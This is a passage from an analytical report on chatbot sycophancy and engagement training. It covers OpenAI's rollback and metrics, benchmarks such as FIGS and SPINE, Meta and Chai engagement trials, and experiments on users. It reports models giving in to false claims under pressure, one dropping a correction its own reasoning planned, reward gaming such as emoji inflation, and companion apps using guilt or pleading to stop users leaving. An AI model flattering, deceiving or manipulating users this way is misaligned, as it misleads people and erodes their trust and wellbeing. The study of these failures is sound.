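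User feedback was a suspected cause of the incident, but it also helped OpenAI discover it. Users who complained publicly explained what was wrong with the replies, whereas the trial had recorded whether people liked them.

### New rules for releases

In May, OpenAI promised to treat model behaviour as it treated other safety risks. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try new versions earlier. These changes address the failure in April, when OpenAI released the update despite testers' unease because the numbers were favourable. The rule still depends on managers being willing to block a popular model that is ready to ship.

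The company also promised to change its feedback by giving heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. It did not explain how it would measure that. Such a measure could also miss harm, since Bob, the convert in Carroll and colleagues' example, would report being satisfied.

User signals continued to shape ChatGPT after the incident. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 with a router that decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model answers each message. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company continuously trains the router on signals that include how often users prefer a response, when they switch models, and whether answers are correct. Although the router only chooses among existing models and cannot create a more flattering one, it could send more conversations to whichever model users find more agreeable.

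In October, OpenAI released an update, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, to improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. That month, as commercial pressure grew, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees whom Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed. He told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

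Altman declared a "code red" at the start of December. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports, citing people familiar with his memo, that he called for a surge of work on ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that he also wanted to make "better use of user signals". Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which relays that report, interprets this as a decision to boost engagement even at the risk of more sycophancy.

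That interpretation goes further than the quoted phrase. Better use of user signals could mean giving thumbs ratings more weight, filtering out flattering replies that users liked, or learning more from corrections. The press accounts show that OpenAI's leaders still regarded user signals and daily use as ways to improve the product seven months after the rollback, but they don't show which signals OpenAI used to train which model.

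### What the GPT-5 figures measure

According to a widely known newspaper summary, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% with GPT-5. The summary appears, for example, in *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*, a June 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article that Hindustan Times republished. The underlying scores in the system card are 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o, 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the reasoning model.

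OpenAI says these numbers reflect "the level of sycophancy". If each reply was marked as either sycophantic or not, a score of 0.145 means that 14.5% of the test replies were sycophantic. If replies could receive partial scores, the same average could come from many mildly flattering replies or a few extreme ones. In either case, the score does not measure how often GPT-4o was sycophantic in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose test messages that resembled real traffic but could elicit a bad response.

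OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of replies from real traffic during early A/B tests. It was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. These results are more relevant to everyday use, but OpenAI called them preliminary and published only the relative change. A 69% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of replies to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%.

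OpenAI used its sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. It was sensible to train directly against a fault the company could detect. But, as with the penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose, training can favour sycophantic answers that the grader misses, so the score may improve more than the behaviour does. Tests by people who had no part in the training are therefore important.

It is still fairly credible that the change was an improvement. GPT-5 did better on both fixed prompts and live traffic, and some users complained that it was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

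### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5. It restored the model for paying subscribers after strong protest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February, and its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) confirms that it did. Outside developers could still use some versions of the model in their own products.

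By the time of the announcement, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. Fortune (2026) estimated this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. That estimate may be too low, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries put ChatGPT's daily audience in the hundreds of millions. If the percentage includes people on the free plan, it also understates demand, because they couldn't select the model.

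Some users who wanted to keep GPT-4o told OpenAI that they needed more time to move creative projects to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. Fortune reports that others felt less connected to the newer GPT-5.2, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that look for health concerns and discourage close relationships with the chatbot. One user wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it.

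These objections are a different kind of evidence from a thumbs-up. Many came from people who had used the model for months, had tried its replacement and could explain what they missed, so their objections were not just impulsive reactions to one flattering reply. A novelist who works better with a warm model has a legitimate complaint when the company replaces it with a colder one.

Still, a considered preference doesn't show that the relationship was good for the person, particularly if long use of the model had shaped that preference. The objectors were also self-selected, since people who had stopped using GPT-4o because it unsettled them had no reason to campaign for its return.

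OpenAI responded to the protests by giving GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and letting users adjust warmth and enthusiasm, so people who want a gentler tone can choose it without the company imposing it on everyone. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warmer was enough to make them endorse more false beliefs, so a developer would need to test each tone separately for sycophancy. Users who choose the friendliest setting may also be those who most want agreement.

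### Sycophancy in late 2026

Developers have continued to report progress, usually relative to their own earlier models. According to the Hindustan Times article, Anthropic sampled a million conversations with Claude in March and April 2026 and found that it was most often sycophantic when people asked for relationship advice. For instance, Claude would agree that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. Anthropic used these findings in training and said that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in relationship guidance half as often as Opus 4.6, with a further reduction in Opus 4.8. Google said in April that it had trained its Gemini models not to reinforce false beliefs, but that statement describes a training goal and includes no figure for how often the models do so.

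Sycophancy persists under pressure in independent tests. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight current models in conversations where a simulated user sent five messages, pushing for a preferred answer and adapting to the model's replies. Another model judged whether the assistant had given way without good reason, flattered the user or otherwise gone beyond the evidence. Across 390 scenarios, the failure rate ranged from 26.2% for xAI's Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4%. Nearly all the failures came after the model's first reply, and they were most common in conversations about family and friends.

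The researchers also separately judged whether each model acknowledged what the user was going through. When they used a system prompt to tell the models to prioritise accuracy, GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate fell to 3.1%, but its failures of empathy rose from 0.9% to 15.5% in a separate set of 110 scenarios. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy fell to 7.4% while failures of empathy rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. The researchers used a third prompt to request both accuracy and proportionate warmth. This reduced Astra's sycophancy to 8.2% without increasing its failures of empathy, so the trade-off is at least partly avoidable, although the researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules.

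*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied more persistent pressure, using a simulated user who held a mistaken belief throughout and challenged the model for up to 25 turns. The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the false claim or stereotype as a general truth. The figures for false claims include the 2–8% of questions, depending on the model, on which the model did not give the correct position even before any pressure.

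| Model | False claim, within 5 turns | False claim, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. DeepSeek's model correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but gave in at the twelfth turn. In its written reasoning, the model had called agreeing a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply. Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the analysed cases where the models gave in, so giving those models more knowledge would not have prevented such failures.

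Neither test measures how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use. One includes 25-turn arguments about traffic lights, which few people have. Pulipaka and colleagues deliberately built difficult scenarios, and when a DeepSeek model failed only one of a scenario's two versions, they kept that version. They also counted mild lapses that a small edit would fix as failures, and only about a third of the failures were more serious. Both teams relied on AI judges, and Tang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to judge every model, including itself.

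Differences in method make it hard to say whether chatbots have improved since 2025. GPT-5's score of 0.052 and GPT-6 Astra's failure rate of 27.4% aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI scored individual responses to prompts resembling its own traffic, while Pulipaka and colleagues scored whole conversations in which the user kept pushing. Anthropic's halved rate is for relationship guidance, where Claude had done worst. A useful comparison would test every company's old and new models on the same private prompts, with the same judge and threshold for failure.

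### What one uncontrolled incident can show

The April incident shows that favourable ratings and return visits can help a sycophantic model pass a major company's release process. This holds even if the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not contribute to the sycophancy, because the company relied on users' approval when it overrode the testers' doubts.

The incident is much weaker evidence of harm. The withdrawn version was available for only a few days, and OpenAI did not publish any measure of how its users fared. In March, before the update, Altman had already begun receiving emails from people having strange, intense conversations with ChatGPT, and GG remained the default after the rollback. The harm alleged in later lawsuits over GPT-4o therefore cannot be attributed to the April thumbs reward just because both involved the same product.

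The update combined a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with memory and fresher data. OpenAI could test the reward's effect more directly by training a version with memory and fresher data but without the new reward, then comparing it with the full update on a sycophancy test. The difference would show how much the reward added. Testing each change alone and then all three together leaves out this version.

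## Other live products tuned on reactions, engagement or leaderboard votes

OpenAI has not published a comparison of ChatGPT with and without its thumbs reward. Chai and Meta have published such comparisons for their own chatbots, in which they randomly gave some users a version that had learned from user behaviour and others a version that had not.

### Chai and the length of a conversation

Irvine and colleagues (2023) used a 6-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on novels, because ordinary dialogue made it bland. The chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and a much smaller reward model chose among them. Over thirty days, the researchers compared three such reward models with the same chatbot without one, testing each version on a separate group of new users.

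| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a gain of 30.3% brings that to 13%.

Favouring replies predicted to keep users writing made conversations much longer, but avoiding replies that users were likely to regenerate raised retention twice as much. Each retention gain has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the size of the difference is uncertain. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, more return visits without much longer sessions would be a fairly good sign, but the model may not fit people attached to a fictional companion.

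Increasing the number of training examples tenfold added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the reward model ten times larger added 5. An app with many users therefore has an advantage that a competitor can't easily buy. Star ratings were less useful, since 84% of them were the maximum of four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings produced no clear gain in conversation length.

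Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk longer and return more often. They measured conversation length, regenerated replies and retention, but not whether users felt better or worse after a month or how often the selected replies agreed with the user. The paper still has the letter X in place of some results, so its minor figures may be unreliable.

### Hearts as a reward at Meta

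Han and colleagues compared the three weights they gave to predicted hearts in a live trial of Meta's general assistant, with at least a million prompts for each weight. The helpfulness scores come from Meta's reward model, and the safety figures come from prompts designed to provoke unsafe replies.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
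|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is only about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies, but the training changed the chatbot for everyone, including people who never click. Its replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

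The chatbot learned to say goodbye from its training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive a heart. The most strongly trained version sometimes tried to end conversations for no reason, and repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply already scores well on helpfulness, which should allow a farewell at the end of a chat but not in the middle.

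They are generous in describing the 28% gain as compatible with maintaining helpfulness and safety, because the version with the largest gain also lost the most helpfulness. They did not test for sycophancy, but their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so it gave the chatbot little incentive to correct users. Ibrahim and colleagues' results also suggest that the warmer tone could have made the chatbot endorse more false beliefs.

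### Engagement as the stated goal

Another team at Meta, working on the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, made engagement its explicit target. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the underlying model. Meta released eight of them between the public launch in July 2024 and April 2025, and the team tested each of the eight for a week on randomly chosen users.

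They measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of the test's measurement periods in which a user engaged at all, and depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. Seven of the eight versions increased both, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

Trained annotators supplied the main reward by choosing the more engaging of two replies. User signals had a smaller role. One model predicted whether the user would write again within ten minutes, another predicted a thumbs-up, and their scores helped to select example replies for training. The team decided against using such predictions directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, partly for these reasons:

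- Users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues liken the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy.
- Users often ignored a clarifying question and then approved of the answer that followed it. The predictor therefore favoured long answers over questions.
- The predictor gave too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed before the latest reply.

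The bias against questions matters for advice. If the man whose sister stopped answering him asks whether to cut her off, the most useful reply may be to ask what happened before that.

The twelfth version failed. A reward model trained on user traffic scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, but a second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so in only 43.7%. In the live test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Training had raised the chatbot's score on one reward model without making it more engaging, and its use of emojis had risen sharply. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. The limit is sensible, but it is meant to protect engagement, so it would not catch a version that engaged people by flattering them.

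Chatbots can also pick up habits that training does not reward. In one experiment, researchers removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot imitated earlier messages in the conversation. Agreement might spread in the same way, though the experiment covered only emojis.

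The team also tracked many other qualities, such as refusals, positive sentiment and preachy tone. Across the 15 versions, positive replies rose from about 45% to 60%, and preachy ones fell from about 25% to under 18%. The drop in preachiness may well be an improvement, since few people like being lectured. But a judge might also count a reply as preachy if it tells someone he is treating his sister unfairly. The paper's list of its most significant metrics includes neither sycophancy nor any measure of user outcomes.

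### Shorter and shorter cycles

Companies have a technical reason to keep collecting feedback. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on data up to September 2024 and tested it on annotators' choices from later live chats. It was right 50–51% of the time, no better than guessing. Both the chatbot and its conversations had changed. In another test, training on prompts from the latest version's traffic increased engagement depth by 10.6% compared with training on older prompts.

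Coding tools have taken this furthest. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described a system of "real-time RL", according to the tutorial site Daily Dose of Data Science. The company turns users' interactions with the live product into reward signals and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Programming suits fast updates because a developer often finds out within minutes whether the code works. A companion app retrained every five hours would go through more than a hundred versions before anyone could ask users how they were doing a month later.

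Research methods are also becoming more personal. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* proposes two ways to train chatbots on ordinary conversations. One uses a person's follow-up message to rewrite an unsatisfactory reply. The other uses a reward model that takes the user's long-term history into account. That history could help a chatbot learn that someone prefers blunt advice, but it would also supply the kind of personal information that Williams and colleagues' models used to single out gameable users. A company would need to test the method's effect on such users before using it in a live product.

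### Votes on a public leaderboard

A company can also tune a model to strangers' votes. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that reward models use, except that each model gets one score R for all its replies:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. If two models are equally accurate but one has a more agreeable manner that wins it 56% of the votes, that model would score about 42 points higher. A 56% share is roughly the largest effect of a single feature that Sharma and colleagues found among crowdworkers.

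As described earlier, Arena voters tend to favour replies that endorse invalid moral and interpersonal claims. A developer who trains on these votes, or enters whichever of several versions attracts the most of them, may also be selecting for such replies.

The problem became public in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 and advertised a very high Arena score. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that score, not the model that developers could download. Arena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, and they changed their submission policy. The downloadable model placed far lower when they ranked it. The gap suggests that conversational tuning can win a model many more votes, although the two versions may have differed in other ways.

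*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises the Arena more broadly as unreliable. Its researchers believe some of the problems emerged as design choices and concessions to certain large providers accumulated. They sent their recommendations to the organisers before publishing, and they credit the organisers with running a demanding academic project that became unexpectedly important.

The Arena's operators also publish rankings that adjust for style. They include differences in length and formatting in the ranking formula, so a model gets less credit for votes that those features explain. Sharma and colleagues similarly separated truthfulness from agreement in crowdworkers' choices. The adjustment works for features that software can count, such as headings and bullet points. Flattery is harder to remove because even a short, plain reply can tell users they were right.

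### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Chai's simplest training label always counts the last reply before a user leaves as a failure, and counts a reply that delays the departure by one message as a success. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what companion apps do when a user is about to leave.

They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Farewells appeared in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of the longest ones. The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply was manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or ignoring the goodbye.

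| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The widely quoted average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Including it lowers the average to 31.2%. Neither figure measures how often real users' farewells meet with manipulation, because the apps differ in size and a language model wrote the users' messages.

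De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion answered either neutrally or with one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

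| Reply to the goodbye | Time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| A hook: there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleading that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

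All five replies kept people in the conversation longer than a neutral farewell did. The researchers' headline figure, a 14-fold increase in engagement, applies only to the number of messages sent after the hook. Time rose about sixfold, or by 82 seconds. Some of the increase is ordinary conversation, since anyone told that there is one more thing will ask what it is. A neutral question might also have kept people talking, but the experiment didn't include one.

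Statistical analysis linked the extra messages to anger for all five tactics, and to curiosity for the hook, so people did not seem to stay because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, even when the companion had just described grabbing their arm, but a system that counts messages would record all these replies as engagement.

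Readers rated every tactic as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. Pleading and physical restraint made them much more inclined to leave the app, warn others and hold the company liable, but the hook had no significant effect on any of these. A company that watched both engagement and complaints would therefore tend to drop the pleading and keep the hook. However, readers were stating their intentions after a single exchange, and real users may behave differently.

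Participants in the experiments were new to the companion and chatted with it for 15 minutes at most. The hook had the same effect after 5 minutes as after 15, but that is a small range. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that De Freitas had earlier found that about half of Replika users were in romantic relationships with their companions. A plea not to leave could affect these users much more strongly.

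The audit recorded only the apps' replies, so it cannot establish that training on engagement caused the manipulative farewells. A developer may have written the tactic into the system prompt, or a user who created a character may have made the character possessive. The underlying model may also have learned from fiction that lovers beg each other to stay. Chai, which had published its method for maximising engagement, had the lowest rate of such farewells among the five commercial apps. That counts somewhat against a simple link, although Chai may have changed its methods since 2023. Flourish produced no manipulative farewells, which shows that a companion app can avoid them, but it differs from the other apps in too many ways to isolate the reason. A direct test would take two copies of a model, train only one on continued conversation, give both the same characters, and compare how they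 respond to a goodbye.

### What a live trial could measure

Chai and Meta assigned users to chatbot versions at random, so differences between large groups can be attributed to the version. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a before-and-after comparison such as OpenAI's rollback. But the outcomes they measured were hearts, messages and return visits, usually over a week and at most over a month. A company could use the same random groups to ask people about loneliness, sleep or regretted decisions. It would have to include people who had stopped using the app, since they may have fared differently.

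Even then, an average could hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose a new version worsens wellbeing by half a standard deviation, a substantial amount, in 1% of users and has no effect on the rest. The average falls by only 0.005 standard deviations. A company would need completed questionnaires from more than 600,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. If it could identify the vulnerable 1% before the trial and survey only them, it would need about 60 people in each group.

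## Randomised experiments: how agreeable chatbots affect the people who use them

Chai and Meta recorded hearts, messages and return visits. Researchers who run their own experiments have far fewer users, but they can ask them about their quarrels, friendships and mood. Since 2024, these researchers have randomly assigned more than 10,000 volunteers to chatbots that differ in how agreeable or affectionate they are. The results are relevant to two of the three claims made against user feedback, that people reward agreement and that agreement harms some of them.

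### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by comparing 11 language models with human advisers. Their paper, which appeared in *Science*, uses three sets of prompts:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice. Human advisers endorsed the asker's behaviour in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was 48% higher.
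- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose authors the forum had judged to be at fault. The models sided with the author in 51% of them.
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed 47%.

The paper's summary reports that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. That figure is close to the average of the three results, so it seems to be a gap in percentage points. A relative increase cannot be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate is zero by design. Because of this design, any mistaken verdict counts as siding with the user, whatever its cause.

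The rates for advice requests and harmful acts also exclude replies that neither endorsed nor rejected the action clearly. The median model gave a clear answer to only 885 of the advice requests. In the preprint of the same work, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the models' rates are still higher than humans' when counted in other ways. They ran these tests between March and August 2025, on models that companies have since replaced.

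Three experiments with 2,405 American participants then tested how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had found them at fault, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight exchanges. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table compares people who received approval with those who received disapproval.

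| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, presumably because they already had a view of what had happened. Neither a friendly tone nor the belief that a person had written the reply affected these judgments. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a disapproving one.

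Yet participants rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the approving chatbot more and gave a 13% higher rating for how likely they were to use it again. Some participants called their chatbot "objective" or "honest", and this was about as common with the approving chatbot as with the disapproving one.

This combination matters for training because every signal a company normally collects would favour the approving chatbot, while the data would not include the apologies that users decide not to make. The reply has also just made the person rating it more confident. Carroll and colleagues described that incentive in theory, and here it appears in a live conversation. Cheng and colleagues think that optimising for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. However, their experiments did not train any models, and higher ratings alone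 do not show what a company's mix of rewards will produce.

The experiments have a more basic weakness in what they compared. For the live chat, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They included neither a neutral chatbot nor a group that used no chatbot, so the results cannot show whether approval hardened people or disapproval softened them. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the live conflicts either, so a person who became less willing to apologise was not necessarily making a mistake.

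Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, testing 1,099 people on conflict scenarios. Its team included two of the researchers from the Cheng study and all three from the warmth-training experiment. After one conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one. The study measured different outcomes from the *Science* paper, so it is not a direct replication, but it suggests that a good part of the earlier effect came from the disapproving replies.

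### Opinions and decisions

Results on political opinions also depend on what the sycophantic chatbot is compared with. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbot also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They preferred this chatbot and considered it unbiased, but considered the disagreeable one highly biased.

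Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that the standard models in those experiments, which were not instructed to agree or disagree, had no effect on attitudes. The shifts therefore show what a chatbot could do if a developer made it agree more, but they are poor evidence about the chatbots people were already using.

Rathje and colleagues' most useful result for developers may be that one-sided facts drove the change in attitudes, whereas validation drove the enjoyment. The effect of one-sided facts fits Chandra and colleagues' simulations, in which a chatbot misled users by selecting true facts. Rathje and colleagues' result also suggests that a developer could present both sides and keep much of what people enjoy. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether a user was responding to the validation or the one-sided facts, so a model trained on it might learn to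 provide both.

Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is the strongest evidence against the worry that ordinary chatbots push people towards extremes. They gave 1,500 participants ten tasks each, from a set of 30 that economists and other social scientists commonly study. In one task, participants decide how much money to send to another person. After reading each task, participants said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending little or a substantial amount. They then made the decision without a chatbot, with an ordinary one or with one told to be more sycophantic.

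The researchers measured polarisation as the difference in average choices between people who had initially leaned in opposite directions. If sycophantic advice hardens people's views, that difference should grow. They also asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82.3% expected the difference to grow.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It flattered people and offered 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. But compared with no chatbot, it reduced the difference between the two groups by 0.22 standard deviations. It significantly reduced polarisation in ten of the tasks and increased it in one. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer.

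The more sycophantic version lost much of this benefit, so sycophancy did affect choices, but it did not significantly polarise them relative to no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think this is because a chatbot that mostly agrees still mentions considerations the user had missed, and the improvement in accuracy supports that. In tasks without a correct answer, a smaller difference between the groups is harder to interpret, because it could mean that users made better-informed choices or only that the chatbot steered everyone towards the same choice.

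The experiment compares an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, in tasks such as investing money or supporting a public policy. This is a different question from the one Cheng and colleagues studied, so the results do not refute theirs. The effects were similar in moral and non-moral tasks, which is evidence against the idea that only non-moral problems are safe. Still, sending money to a stranger is unlike deciding whether to forgive a sister. In a family quarrel, the user supplies all the evidence and the chatbot has little independent information to add.

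Agreement can also hinder people when they need to look for evidence against their own idea. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) used a classic psychological task for detecting confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes. Conlon and Schwardmann cite this work as evidence that using AI can heighten that bias.

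### Several weeks of use

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week study with 1,364 American adults to see whether small effects build up or wear off after the first conversation. They assigned people to a sycophantic, a neutral or a challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal problem in each of 12 sessions. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because agreement could do harm in those cases.

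Compared with the neutral group, people who used the sycophantic chatbot became more inclined to seek its advice relative to advice from friends and family. The gap between the two sources was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 points versus 5.70). They spent no less time with other people, showed no loss of intellectual humility and did not differ in emotional wellbeing.

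Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot which makes people feel understood without effort raises the standard by which they judge their friends. This fits another of their experiments, in which people who had one sycophantic conversation then expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem.

The fall in social satisfaction should be interpreted with some caution. The researchers registered social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure rather than a main one. They also measured it only in weekly surveys, which the group without a chatbot did not complete. Without that comparison, the sycophantic chatbot may have lowered satisfaction, or the neutral one may have raised it.

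Agreement is only one way to make a chatbot appealing. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how much a chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship. At the high end it joked, expressed emotions, claimed life experiences and showed interest in its bond with the user, and at the low end it was cold and formal. A relationship-seeking chatbot can be affectionate without agreeing with the user, so the results bear on sycophancy only indirectly.

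The researchers varied the strength of this behaviour by identifying a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to it, then adding or subtracting that pattern with a strength λ between −1 and +1. This method, called a steering vector, gives finer control than written instructions, and users can't easily override it through conversation. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths and asked them to chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Separately, they randomised whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier chats. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

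The study's central distinction is between liking an experience and wanting to continue it. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because participants came to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the others more so. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

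People's desire for the chatbots did not fade in the same way. Those who used relationship-seeking chatbots felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and the difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in having AI companions in future. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

For some participants, liking fell while wanting rose, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of developing dependency. They found this pattern in 23% of people, but that percentage alone proves little, because random variation in ratings would produce some of these cases anyway. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative, and it showed one more person with the pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the conversations were also about personal matters, it was one more for every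 11. The pattern is not a diagnosis of addiction. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access.

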